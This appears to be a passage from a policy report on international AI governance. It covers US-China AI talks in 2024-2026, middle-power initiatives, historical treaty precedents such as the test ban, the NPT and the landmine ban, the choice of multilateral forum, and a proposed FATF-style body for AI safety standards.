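Each of 193 states would have to accept with a probability of about 0.9998 for the group to have the same chance of unanimity as the pair. On these numbers, adding the other 191 states brings in a tenth of the computing power and makes failure almost certain.

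But real governments don't decide independently. Many follow an ally or a regional bloc. If the 193 states moved as ten blocs, each with the same 0.98 chance of accepting, the chance of unanimity would be 0.82. Drafters also change a text when they hear that a state will refuse it, which raises every state's chance of accepting. Dependence can also make agreement less likely, because one prominent refusal makes it easier for other doubtful states to refuse. The United States and China depend on each other's decisions even more, since neither is likely to accept limits unless the other does. A probability of 0.98 is also very optimistic for both of them if the text would slow their own developers.

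Wide agreement looks unlikely mainly because the calculation assumes unanimity. If the text instead binds only the states that accept it, the same 0.98 probability of acceptance per state produces, on average, about 189 members out of 193. The result then depends on which four stay out. A small group can write the text and open it to everyone, and a refusal by a minor state does little harm.

Computing power is a poor guide to which refusals are minor. The panel's figures leave out smaller clusters, and national totals don't show who is using the machines. Chinese firms, for example, have rented advanced American chips in data centres abroad. People can also run a downloadable model far from the supercomputer that trained it. Some states with few supercomputers control something the others need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose lithography machines are as vital to the AI boom as Nvidia's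 chips, according to The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026). The 90 percent figure is also an upper limit, because each government would still have to make its companies comply.

### How three powers opened the 1963 test ban to others

The 1963 test ban is a good example of a treaty that a few states wrote and many joined. Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, negotiated it in Moscow between 15 and 25 July. They could work this quickly because a disarmament committee of 18 states in Geneva had been arguing over a test ban since March 1962, and the Americans and British had given it a draft on atmospheric tests in August 1962. The three also left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

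They signed on 5 August and opened the treaty to all states three days later. More than 100 signed within months. The treaty spared these states most radioactive fallout, and they gave up very little because hardly any of them planned to test a bomb.

They gained little say. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. A third of the parties can demand a conference to consider amendments, and in January 1991 they held one to seek a ban on underground tests as well. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and the treaty stayed as it was.

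France and China refused to join. China called the treaty a fraud, exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France stopped its atmospheric tests in 1974. The treaty survived, probably because the three original parties had carried out the great majority of tests and did not think two smaller programmes were a reason to start again. Holdouts may do more damage to an AI agreement. If one developer outside it released a model that could help people design pathogens, restraint by everyone else would not protect the victims.

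### What other states changed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required much more of the states that had not written it. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out its core in private, which put some strain on American relations with West Germany. On 24 August 1967 they gave the Geneva committee separate but identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not agreed on it.

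Other governments then changed the text. The drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico asked for a binding article on it, and a version of this became Article VI, which obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. Mexico also obtained an article protecting the right of regions to ban nuclear weapons, as Latin American states had just done. Italy and others did not want a treaty of unlimited duration, so the final version provided for a conference after 25 years to decide on an extension. Members of Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, won the right to arrange inspections jointly.

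This took about ten months. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India abstained and never joined. It objected that five states could keep their weapons while everyone else gave up the option, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. Many states that joined have complained ever since that Article VI sets no deadline.

An AI agreement could resemble either treaty. If Washington and Beijing promised to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and invited others to sign, most states would lose nothing. A rule about who may train frontier models would be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states would have to accept a lasting disadvantage, and they would expect to change the text and get something in return. In both cases, Washington and Beijing would first need to agree on a text, and so far they have not.

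### The United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Each side published its own account of the meeting.

Xi and President Joe Biden made the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November. Both governments included it in their official summaries of the meeting. That makes it the clearest commitment on AI between them, though neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

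The second Trump administration made a new start at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where the U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The two sides explained the agreement differently at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pointed to the American lead in AI. Chinese state media and commentators held that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times (2026) reported. Both explanations may have helped, because each government could present the talks as a sign of its own strength.

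Arranging the first round took all summer. Two sources told Reuters that the two governments were planning talks devoted exclusively to AI, but a White House official said no such meeting was planned for mid-September (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). One of the sources said Washington had raised the idea of asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic and trade talks, with AI as one item. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, after trade.

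The Washington summit that week produced the firmest result so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words, but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

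Both governments accepted that they had agreed to set up a channel, but they still had to build it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results in Washington might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

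Officials gave differing accounts of the talks. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the two sides had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS. A day later, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent saying that the dialogue had begun. Both accounts can be true if the technical talks were the first step of the dialogue. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

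### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and there are conflicting accounts of what they agreed about AI. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On CNBC, Bessent described a more specific agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

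The Chinese readout supports less than this. The only new step it attributes to both presidents is an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In the fuller Chinese text, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump separately says they should cooperate more on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The text does not mention guardrails, military AI or chips.

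Some news reports blurred the difference. Bloomberg's account, published in The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, presented the remarks as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, and noted that the United States had not yet published its own version of the talks. Later in November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* treated the military understanding as settled, based on Bessent's statement, but reported that neither government had explained how it would work.

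The official record shows that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up a plan for the relationship as a whole, and that each spoke in favour of working together on AI. Accounts of the guardrails and the military understanding come only from American officials, who spoke afterwards. Bessent may well be right, since his account is close to Xi's remark about human control and extends what both governments had affirmed in Lima. But it is hard to hold China to commitments that only American officials have described. The presidents could put things in writing when they wanted to. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that on the same day they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

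Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments published the same sentence on military AI, that would settle the question.

### The attempt to tie chips to the talks

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on another. China raised chips at the first AI meeting in Geneva, and the issue has remained closely associated with the talks. The explicit bargain, however, is about minerals. Under the 2025 trade truce, the Trump administration would hold off new technology restrictions in return for a steady flow of critical minerals from China, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. In September, the two presidents extended the truce to 10 January 2027. American officials complain that the minerals are arriving too slowly.

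On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule that requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on the day of the summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and told reporters he did not want to "insult China just before you get there".

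Beijing could have refused at this point to discuss AI safety without relief on chips. Xi instead said that the two sides should manage the disagreements they could not yet resolve, and he kept AI risk on the list of subjects for cooperation. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. These statements are some evidence that the two governments can keep AI safety separate from chips, at least while the safety talks require little of either.

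One good meeting is limited evidence, because China had reasons to avoid a quarrel that week, including its hope that Trump would restrain the officials who wanted more controls. He Weiwen, a researcher at the Center for China and Globalization, told Global Times (2026) that Washington had to take concrete steps to undo the damage. Bessent handles both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so a collapse of the truce could easily stop both. The Straits Times reported that William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress takes office in January.

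Formal linkage would make a safety agreement harder to reach for another reason. Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, Global Times reported. A Chinese demand for advanced chips would conflict with keeping that lead, but an incident channel would not.

### The initiative of Norway, Finland, Canada and France

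The other effort of that autumn began among leaders who doubted that Washington would act. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to ask him to join. Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Macron's government was asking the Security Council to take up AI.

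Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the two-page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also propose that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

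The first signatories of the call for global oversight of frontier AI models came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, but also non-Western states such as Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 20 countries, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The call does not create an institution or define the thresholds.

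France took its own route on 9 November, when it and five other governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The declaration had fewer than a third as many government signatories as the September call, but they promised more. Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

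### Starting without the two leaders

The middle powers' best reason to go ahead is that waiting gives Washington a veto over the whole subject. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued against constraining frontier AI with new global governance structures, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*. Much of what the middle powers want does not need American consent. They can agree among themselves on how to test models and report incidents, and have a draft ready if a crisis changes minds elsewhere.

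Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology. As an example of dependence, the column in The National notes that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic for the first time did not give Britain's AI safety institute access to its latest model. A group of states with large markets and a supplier like ASML would have more bargaining power than Britain alone, though agreeing to use it is much harder than signing a declaration.

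However, the states pushing hardest for controls mainly use AI that others develop. Reporter.gr reports that many analysts doubt a body for setting global standards would have much effect without American and Chinese support. In the worked example, a group without those two countries covers at most a tenth of the largest machines. In the precedents of 1963 and 1968, the states that had the weapons wrote the text and invited the others to join. The middle powers are attempting the reverse, and they have no obvious way to make Washington or Beijing sign. A later American government may even find it harder to adopt a text that Trump already regards as globalist than to adopt a new one.

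Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects to seeking a worldwide agreement because it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to hold developers liable. This would be faster where a suitable law exists, but it would not help a country whose laws cannot reach the developer. Governments can also enforce existing laws while they negotiate.

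The case for starting without the leading states is therefore much stronger for testing and incident reports than for limits on what developers may build. Even a small group can benefit from shared test methods, but limits would mostly bind states with little AI development to restrict. Having American companies in Paris also gives the group some influence in the United States, although a company cannot commit its government by signing.

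The two efforts already overlap on one subject, model testing. Bessent wants to compare testing methods with China, and the Paris signatories have promised to publish results in a common format. If American and Chinese officials found that format useful, they could adopt it without joining anything or admitting they had followed someone else's lead.

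## Choosing among multilateral forums

In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of a rival group, China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Neither group requires much of its members yet, so Kazakhstan gave up little by joining both. A government that wants a forum to produce something, such as a common format for testing frontier models, has to choose more carefully, because the forum largely determines who can block the text and who will follow it.

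### How forums differ

A forum's membership and decision rule have to be judged together. In July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The General Assembly can vote instead of seeking consensus, but its resolutions on AI aren't binding.

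A forum's mandate can rule out a subject before anyone proposes it. The resolution that created the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance confined it to non-military AI. Tanner and colleagues report that Secretary-General António Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the first session. But delegates had no authority to negotiate them there.

The chair usually writes the first draft and judges when an objection is serious enough to block the draft. A secretariat keeps the records and does the work between meetings. The AI summit series has no permanent secretariat, so each host starts with new staff and often a new theme. Technical capacity matters most when the subject is how to test a model. The national AI safety institutes have staff who can do this, but most G20 foreign ministries do not.

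The host has some influence over the guest list, the timetable and the draft. In the summit series, the host government changes each time. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). WAICO will have its permanent headquarters in Shanghai, so China will keep whatever advantage comes with hosting.

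### Three theories of forum choice

Marc Busch, a political scientist at Georgetown University, studied trade disputes that a government could take either to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or to a regional body. In *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007), he argued that governments consider where a ruling will be useful later as well as where they are most likely to win. A WTO ruling sets a precedent for all members, so the winner can use it against many other countries but may also face it in later disputes. A government with similar trade barriers of its own may therefore prefer a regional ruling, which affects fewer relationships, or no ruling at all.

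Texts adopted by one AI forum can spread to others, much as rulings do in forums that issue them. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles on AI in 2019, and G20 leaders endorsed them in Osaka that year. The Global Partnership on AI, which now has 46 members, requires new members to endorse them. The official who took the text to Osaka acknowledges in a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo that many of those countries had no part in writing the principles. A government drafting a testing standard for a small group should therefore consider whether it would accept the same standard from a larger one.

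Laurence Helfer's *Regime Shifting* (2004) describes a slower strategy, in which governments move lawmaking on a subject from one regime, or set of rules and institutions, to another. In the 1980s the United States and Europe moved patents and copyright from a specialised UN agency to trade talks, where they could offer market access in return for stricter protection. Those talks produced the WTO's TRIPS agreement in 1994. Developing countries and campaigners then took their complaints about TRIPS to bodies dealing with health, biodiversity and human rights.

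Those bodies couldn't amend TRIPS, but they gave its critics resolutions, guidelines and expert reports to take back to the WTO. In 2001 WTO ministers declared in Doha that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. In Helfer's mechanism, a coalition first develops an alternative in a forum where it has more support, then brings it back to the forum with the binding rules.

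In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane place such moves in a broader theory of how coalitions use one multilateral institution to challenge another, either by shifting to an existing body or by creating a competitor. A coalition does this when it is dissatisfied with an institution, cannot get the reform it wants from inside, and has a credible alternative. For example, Germany and its partners founded a separate agency for renewable energy in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency paid too little attention to it.

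WAICO looks like a competitor of this kind, but China was not shut out of the UN, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in 2024. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expected China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. That would be closer to Helfer's second stage than to an attempt to replace the UN. If Basu is right, other governments should watch how WAICO members vote at the UN as well as what they sign within WAICO.

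### The AI forums compared

The forums differ most in how they reach decisions, and several avoid making any that bind their members.

| Forum | Who belongs | How it decides | Notable absentees | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | States discuss, and the co-chairs summarise | None formally | One session, with no negotiated commitments |
| AI summit series | Governments invited by the host | The host seeks signatures for a declaration | Depends on the host and the text | Bletchley Declaration, safety institutes, International AI Safety Report |
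| G7 | Seven wealthy democracies, plus the EU | Consensus | China, India | Hiroshima AI Process and its code of conduct for developers |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | South Africa in 2026 | Carolina Principles |
| WAICO | 37 states by early August 2026 | A Council decides, with details still to settle | United States, Japan, India, all EU states | Founding agreement |
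| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Members sign non-binding texts that the US State Department coordinates | China, Russia | Supply-chain declaration, a fund, a pilot project in Panama |
| Network of AI safety institutes | About ten national bodies and the EU | Technical staff agree on joint work | China | Joint test exercises |

The UN dialogue came out of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in 2024. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session, which had a plenary on each of four themes: opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight. Companies, researchers and campaigners took part alongside governments.

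This design avoids the difficulty Baerbock described, because a state can't veto a summary that commits nobody, but it also means the dialogue can't produce an agreement. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a private meeting in July saw the dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. Both groups may be right, since the dialogue is a good place to learn what 193 governments want but a poor one for negotiating a rule on frontier models. Its second session, in May 2027, comes about a month before the Geneva summit, so a government could try out an idea at the dialogue and collect signatures at the summit.

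WAICO has a more conventional structure. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. Any state may join. Caixin Global (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system, though Guterres attended the signing. WAICO's first priority is helping members develop and use AI, followed by matching countries that need the technology with suppliers and supporting the UN's work. India's World also lists technical standards, through which a development organisation could start to affect safety.

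A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had treated China's 2025 proposal as the starting point for a treaty body that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The founding agreement's priorities include little of this. Participants at the July meeting thought the launch was more about appearances than commitments, and noted the lack of Western members. They also said that few African countries had joined, although ten of the 29 founders are African and three more African states joined soon afterwards.

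WAICO's 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and population, according to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC. SESEC adds that most of them have limited technical capabilities. WAICO is therefore well suited to collecting votes but not to restraining frontier developers, with China's as the main exception.

Pax Silica has the opposite strengths. Its members include the Netherlands. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* describes it as a "coalition of capabilities" that combines Qatari money, Israeli engineering and Filipino assembly. The American plan of July 2025 had already offered AI exports first to countries that joined an American "AI alliance" and aligned their export controls with Washington's, according to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*. Pax Silica gained ten partners at the June 2026 summit. But Tanner and colleagues report that the State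 Department has published no roadmap. It is offering three grants of $1 million to $50 million each. Many signatories mainly want assurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

These states could put real pressure on an AI developer because they make things it needs. However, the group exists to speed up production, and Washington would have to agree to any change of purpose. A Prothom Alo columnist, citing Reuters, writes that the State Department was preparing to press its partners to choose sides in the AI competition. If the department does so, Kazakhstan's double membership may not last.

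### How the landmine ban left a consensus forum

The campaign to ban anti-personnel mines is the best-known case of governments leaving a forum to finish a treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate, already covered mines. Its members met between September 1995 and May 1996 to strengthen the rules, but they worked by consensus, and several military powers wanted to keep their mines. The resulting protocol banned mines that detectors cannot find and required many others to destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, but it did not ban all anti-personnel mines.

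Canada then invited governments to Ottawa in October 1996 and let them choose whether to endorse the goal of a ban and take part fully, or only observe. Fifty endorsed it. On the last day, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the governments by inviting them all to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. Austria wrote the drafts, and governments discussed them at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels.

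The United States at first preferred the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva, because it included Russia and China. That conference never began negotiations on mines. In August 1997 the United States decided to join the final talks in Oslo, which started on 1 September. It asked for an exception for mines in Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep systems that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so the United States could not block a decision alone and needed supporters. It found too few and withdrew its proposals. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation.

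The Ottawa process produced a full ban on anti-personnel mines, but the states that stayed out included the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which held most of the world's remaining stockpiles. All five of these major military powers eventually accepted the weaker protocol negotiated by consensus in the CCW.

The ban still led its members to destroy more than 55 million stored mines, and the trade in mines has almost disappeared. But the absence of some powers later weakened the treaty. Russia, which had not joined, used mines widely in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

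This is some evidence against the view that power decides the result whatever the forum. The weapons and the main governments were the same in 1996 and 1997, but a new venue and voting rule produced a much stronger text. Sceptics can answer that the powerful states' behaviour changed far less than the text did. That is the more worrying point for AI, because a country that gives up frontier models is still exposed to everyone else's, while a country that gives up mines makes its own fields safer even if its neighbours keep theirs.

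### Two rival cyber groups at the UN

In cyber security, states on both sides of a dispute set up competing forums and later gave up one. Since 2004 the UN had convened small groups of government experts to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace. The 2015 group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group, with 25 members, failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed about how international law applied.

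In December 2018 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on what to do next. The Russian resolution created an open-ended working group in which every UN member could take part, and passed by 119 votes to 46. The American resolution created another expert group of 25 states, and passed by 138 to 12. At least 64 of the UN's 193 members must have voted for both. Many governments evidently did not want to choose between the United States and Russia, or thought they would lose nothing by having two groups.

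Both groups worked by consensus and adopted their reports in 2021, the open group in March and the expert group in May. The open group's chair, the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, put disputed material in a separate chair's summary, which states did not have to approve. The open group gave all UN members a chance to affirm the 2015 norms. The expert group could go into more detail about what the norms required, and it also mentioned the laws of war, which the open group had left out of its agreed text.

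The rivalry may have helped, because neither sponsor would have wanted its own group to be the one that failed. The chairs also kept in touch, which reduced the risk of contradictory reports. But small delegations had to follow two sets of meetings on the same subject, and a government could always complain that the important decisions belonged in the other group.

In late 2021, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports and supported a single open group until 2025. The Assembly did not renew the expert group. Russia thus got the open format it had wanted. France, Egypt and others had already proposed a permanent forum, which states agreed to create in July 2025. The talks continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 but produced no binding rules.

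The cyber case is weaker evidence than the landmine case that a forum can change the outcome. Groups with very different memberships reached broadly similar conclusions within three months of each other. The sponsors' willingness to agree in 2021 seems to have mattered more than the size of the group. The cyber case does show that rival AI forums could merge later if their texts remain compatible, and that the larger one may survive.

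### Talks on military AI

Since the UN dialogue excludes military AI, governments discuss it elsewhere. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) wrote that governments had been "ineffectual" at regulating autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Members of the CCW, the convention that fell short of banning mines, began discussing these weapons in 2014 and have had a formal expert group on them since 2017. The group's main early product was a 2019 list of 11 guiding principles, one of which is that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

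In 2023 the members told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement, without saying whether it would be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft as states commented on it. By September 2025, 42 states considered the draft good enough to begin negotiations, but the consensus rule still allowed the others to block negotiations.

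Austria and other supporters of a treaty therefore opened a second route through the General Assembly. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with four against. Further resolutions led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which included states that don't belong to the CCW. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution on the subject by 156 to 5, with Russia and the United States among those voting against.

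A majority that size could start treaty negotiations without the CCW's permission, much as Canada did. In 2017 the General Assembly convened talks that produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have to decide whether they want a similar result. A ban might discourage companies and smaller armed forces from developing the weapons. But it would do little to restrain the armies most likely to use them, and the governments of those armies could cite the treaty as a reason to stop talking in the CCW.

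A third forum, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started with a broader and less demanding agenda. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 supported a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration. The United States and China did not sign. Support fell even though none of the three texts was binding, so keeping a text non-binding does not guarantee that the major powers will continue to endorse it.

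The most recent understanding on military AI, which Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting, concerns human involvement and was reached outside these forums. Other governments could ask Washington and Beijing to repeat it in the CCW, and China's response would show whether it accepts Bessent's account.

### Whether it helps to negotiate at home

Governments compete to host talks, and there is some experimental evidence that hosts do better. In *Location in Negotiation* (2011), the management researchers Graham Brown and Markus Baer let one participant settle into an office and personalize it, for example by choosing a chair and decorating the room. A visiting participant then bargained with the host over a price, one as buyer and the other as seller. The hosts did better in either role. The University of British Columbia, where Brown worked, put their advantage at between 60 and 160 percent.

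Brown and Baer attributed much of the difference to confidence. Visitors felt less sure of themselves in someone else's space, and when the researchers raised the visitors' confidence beforehand, the disadvantage disappeared. This suggests that visiting negotiators should prepare well and, if possible, arrive early enough to get used to the place.

The effect is unlikely to be the same size in diplomacy. The participants bargained once, over a single number, with nobody to consult. An ambassador has years of practice and instructions from home, and any agreement needs approval from people who did not take part in the talks. Talks on AI also cover many subjects, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. The SALT delegations alternated between Helsinki and Vienna, so neither side hosted.

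A diplomatic host has other advantages that the experiments didn't test. It can decide when a session ends or whose draft delegates see first, and it can pressure guests who don't want to embarrass it. But a host also wants its meeting to succeed, and guests who know this can hold out for concessions on the last day. A government that badly needs an agreed text may therefore get better terms at a meeting someone else hosts.

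### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026 that no current forum is adequate. Since China and the United States are unlikely to accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, he proposed a new organisation that would set safety standards and check whether governments have put them into law. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism.

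The FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration and has no treaty. It reviews each country's laws and regulators rather than inspecting banks, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Banks face extra checks and large potential fines when they deal with a listed country, so many stop doing business there. According to Trager, the FATF's membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

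An AI body could start in the same way, with a declaration by leaders or ministers. Its standards might bar companies from releasing models that create serious biological risks, and require outside evaluation. They might also allow AI systems to develop their own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop the process. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines from a listed country, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Trager believes governments could set this up within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

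Others had proposed similar designs earlier in the year. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that finance was a better model than nuclear arms control, because private firms build AI on commercial infrastructure, while nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States when he met G7 leaders in June, according to Brookings. Tech Policy Press reported that the proposed body resembles FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Trager's proposal has the advantage of not starting under American leadership, because China would find such leadership hard to accept.

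Trager's proposal makes good use of small groups, since the G7 can found an organisation without China's consent and open it to others later. The proposal also avoids inspections, which have held up arms control talks since the 1950s. Public records show whether a country requires its companies to report AI incidents, so checking this doesn't require access to laboratories.

The FATF learned that passing laws was not enough, and in 2013 it began to assess separately whether countries' rules worked in practice. Trager would monitor compliance using data from cloud providers and information from developers, but the proposed body would be judging those companies' own governments. A secret training run would also be harder to trace than a bank transfer between two institutions that both keep records.

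The FATF's history is also less encouraging about timing. It issued its standards within a year of its founding, but it did not publish its first blacklist until 2000, 11 years after it was founded, and China did not join until 2007. Trager's estimate of months is therefore reasonable for creating the body but probably too short for making it effective.

The hardest problem is who would apply the pressure. The FATF's lists hurt the countries on them because banks everywhere need access to dollars, and the United States supported the system from the start. In AI, members might have to list the United States or China. The Dutch government would have to be willing to cut off supplies of the machines needed to make American companies' chips, even though it relies on Washington for its defence. Trump has said he will reject any "globalist" scheme, and Beijing could easily see the trading rule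 as another export control.

The body Trager proposes therefore looks most promising for bringing many smaller countries up to a common standard, and for having that standard ready if one of the two leading powers changes its mind. The Paris group, which plans to develop a common way to evaluate models, could supply a first draft of the standard.

### Many forums or one

A new body would also join a crowded field. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) thinks this crowding is a strength. He and his colleagues at Cambridge studied 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. They found that very different bodies had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and security cooperation, although they had expected institutions to have split along geopolitical lines.

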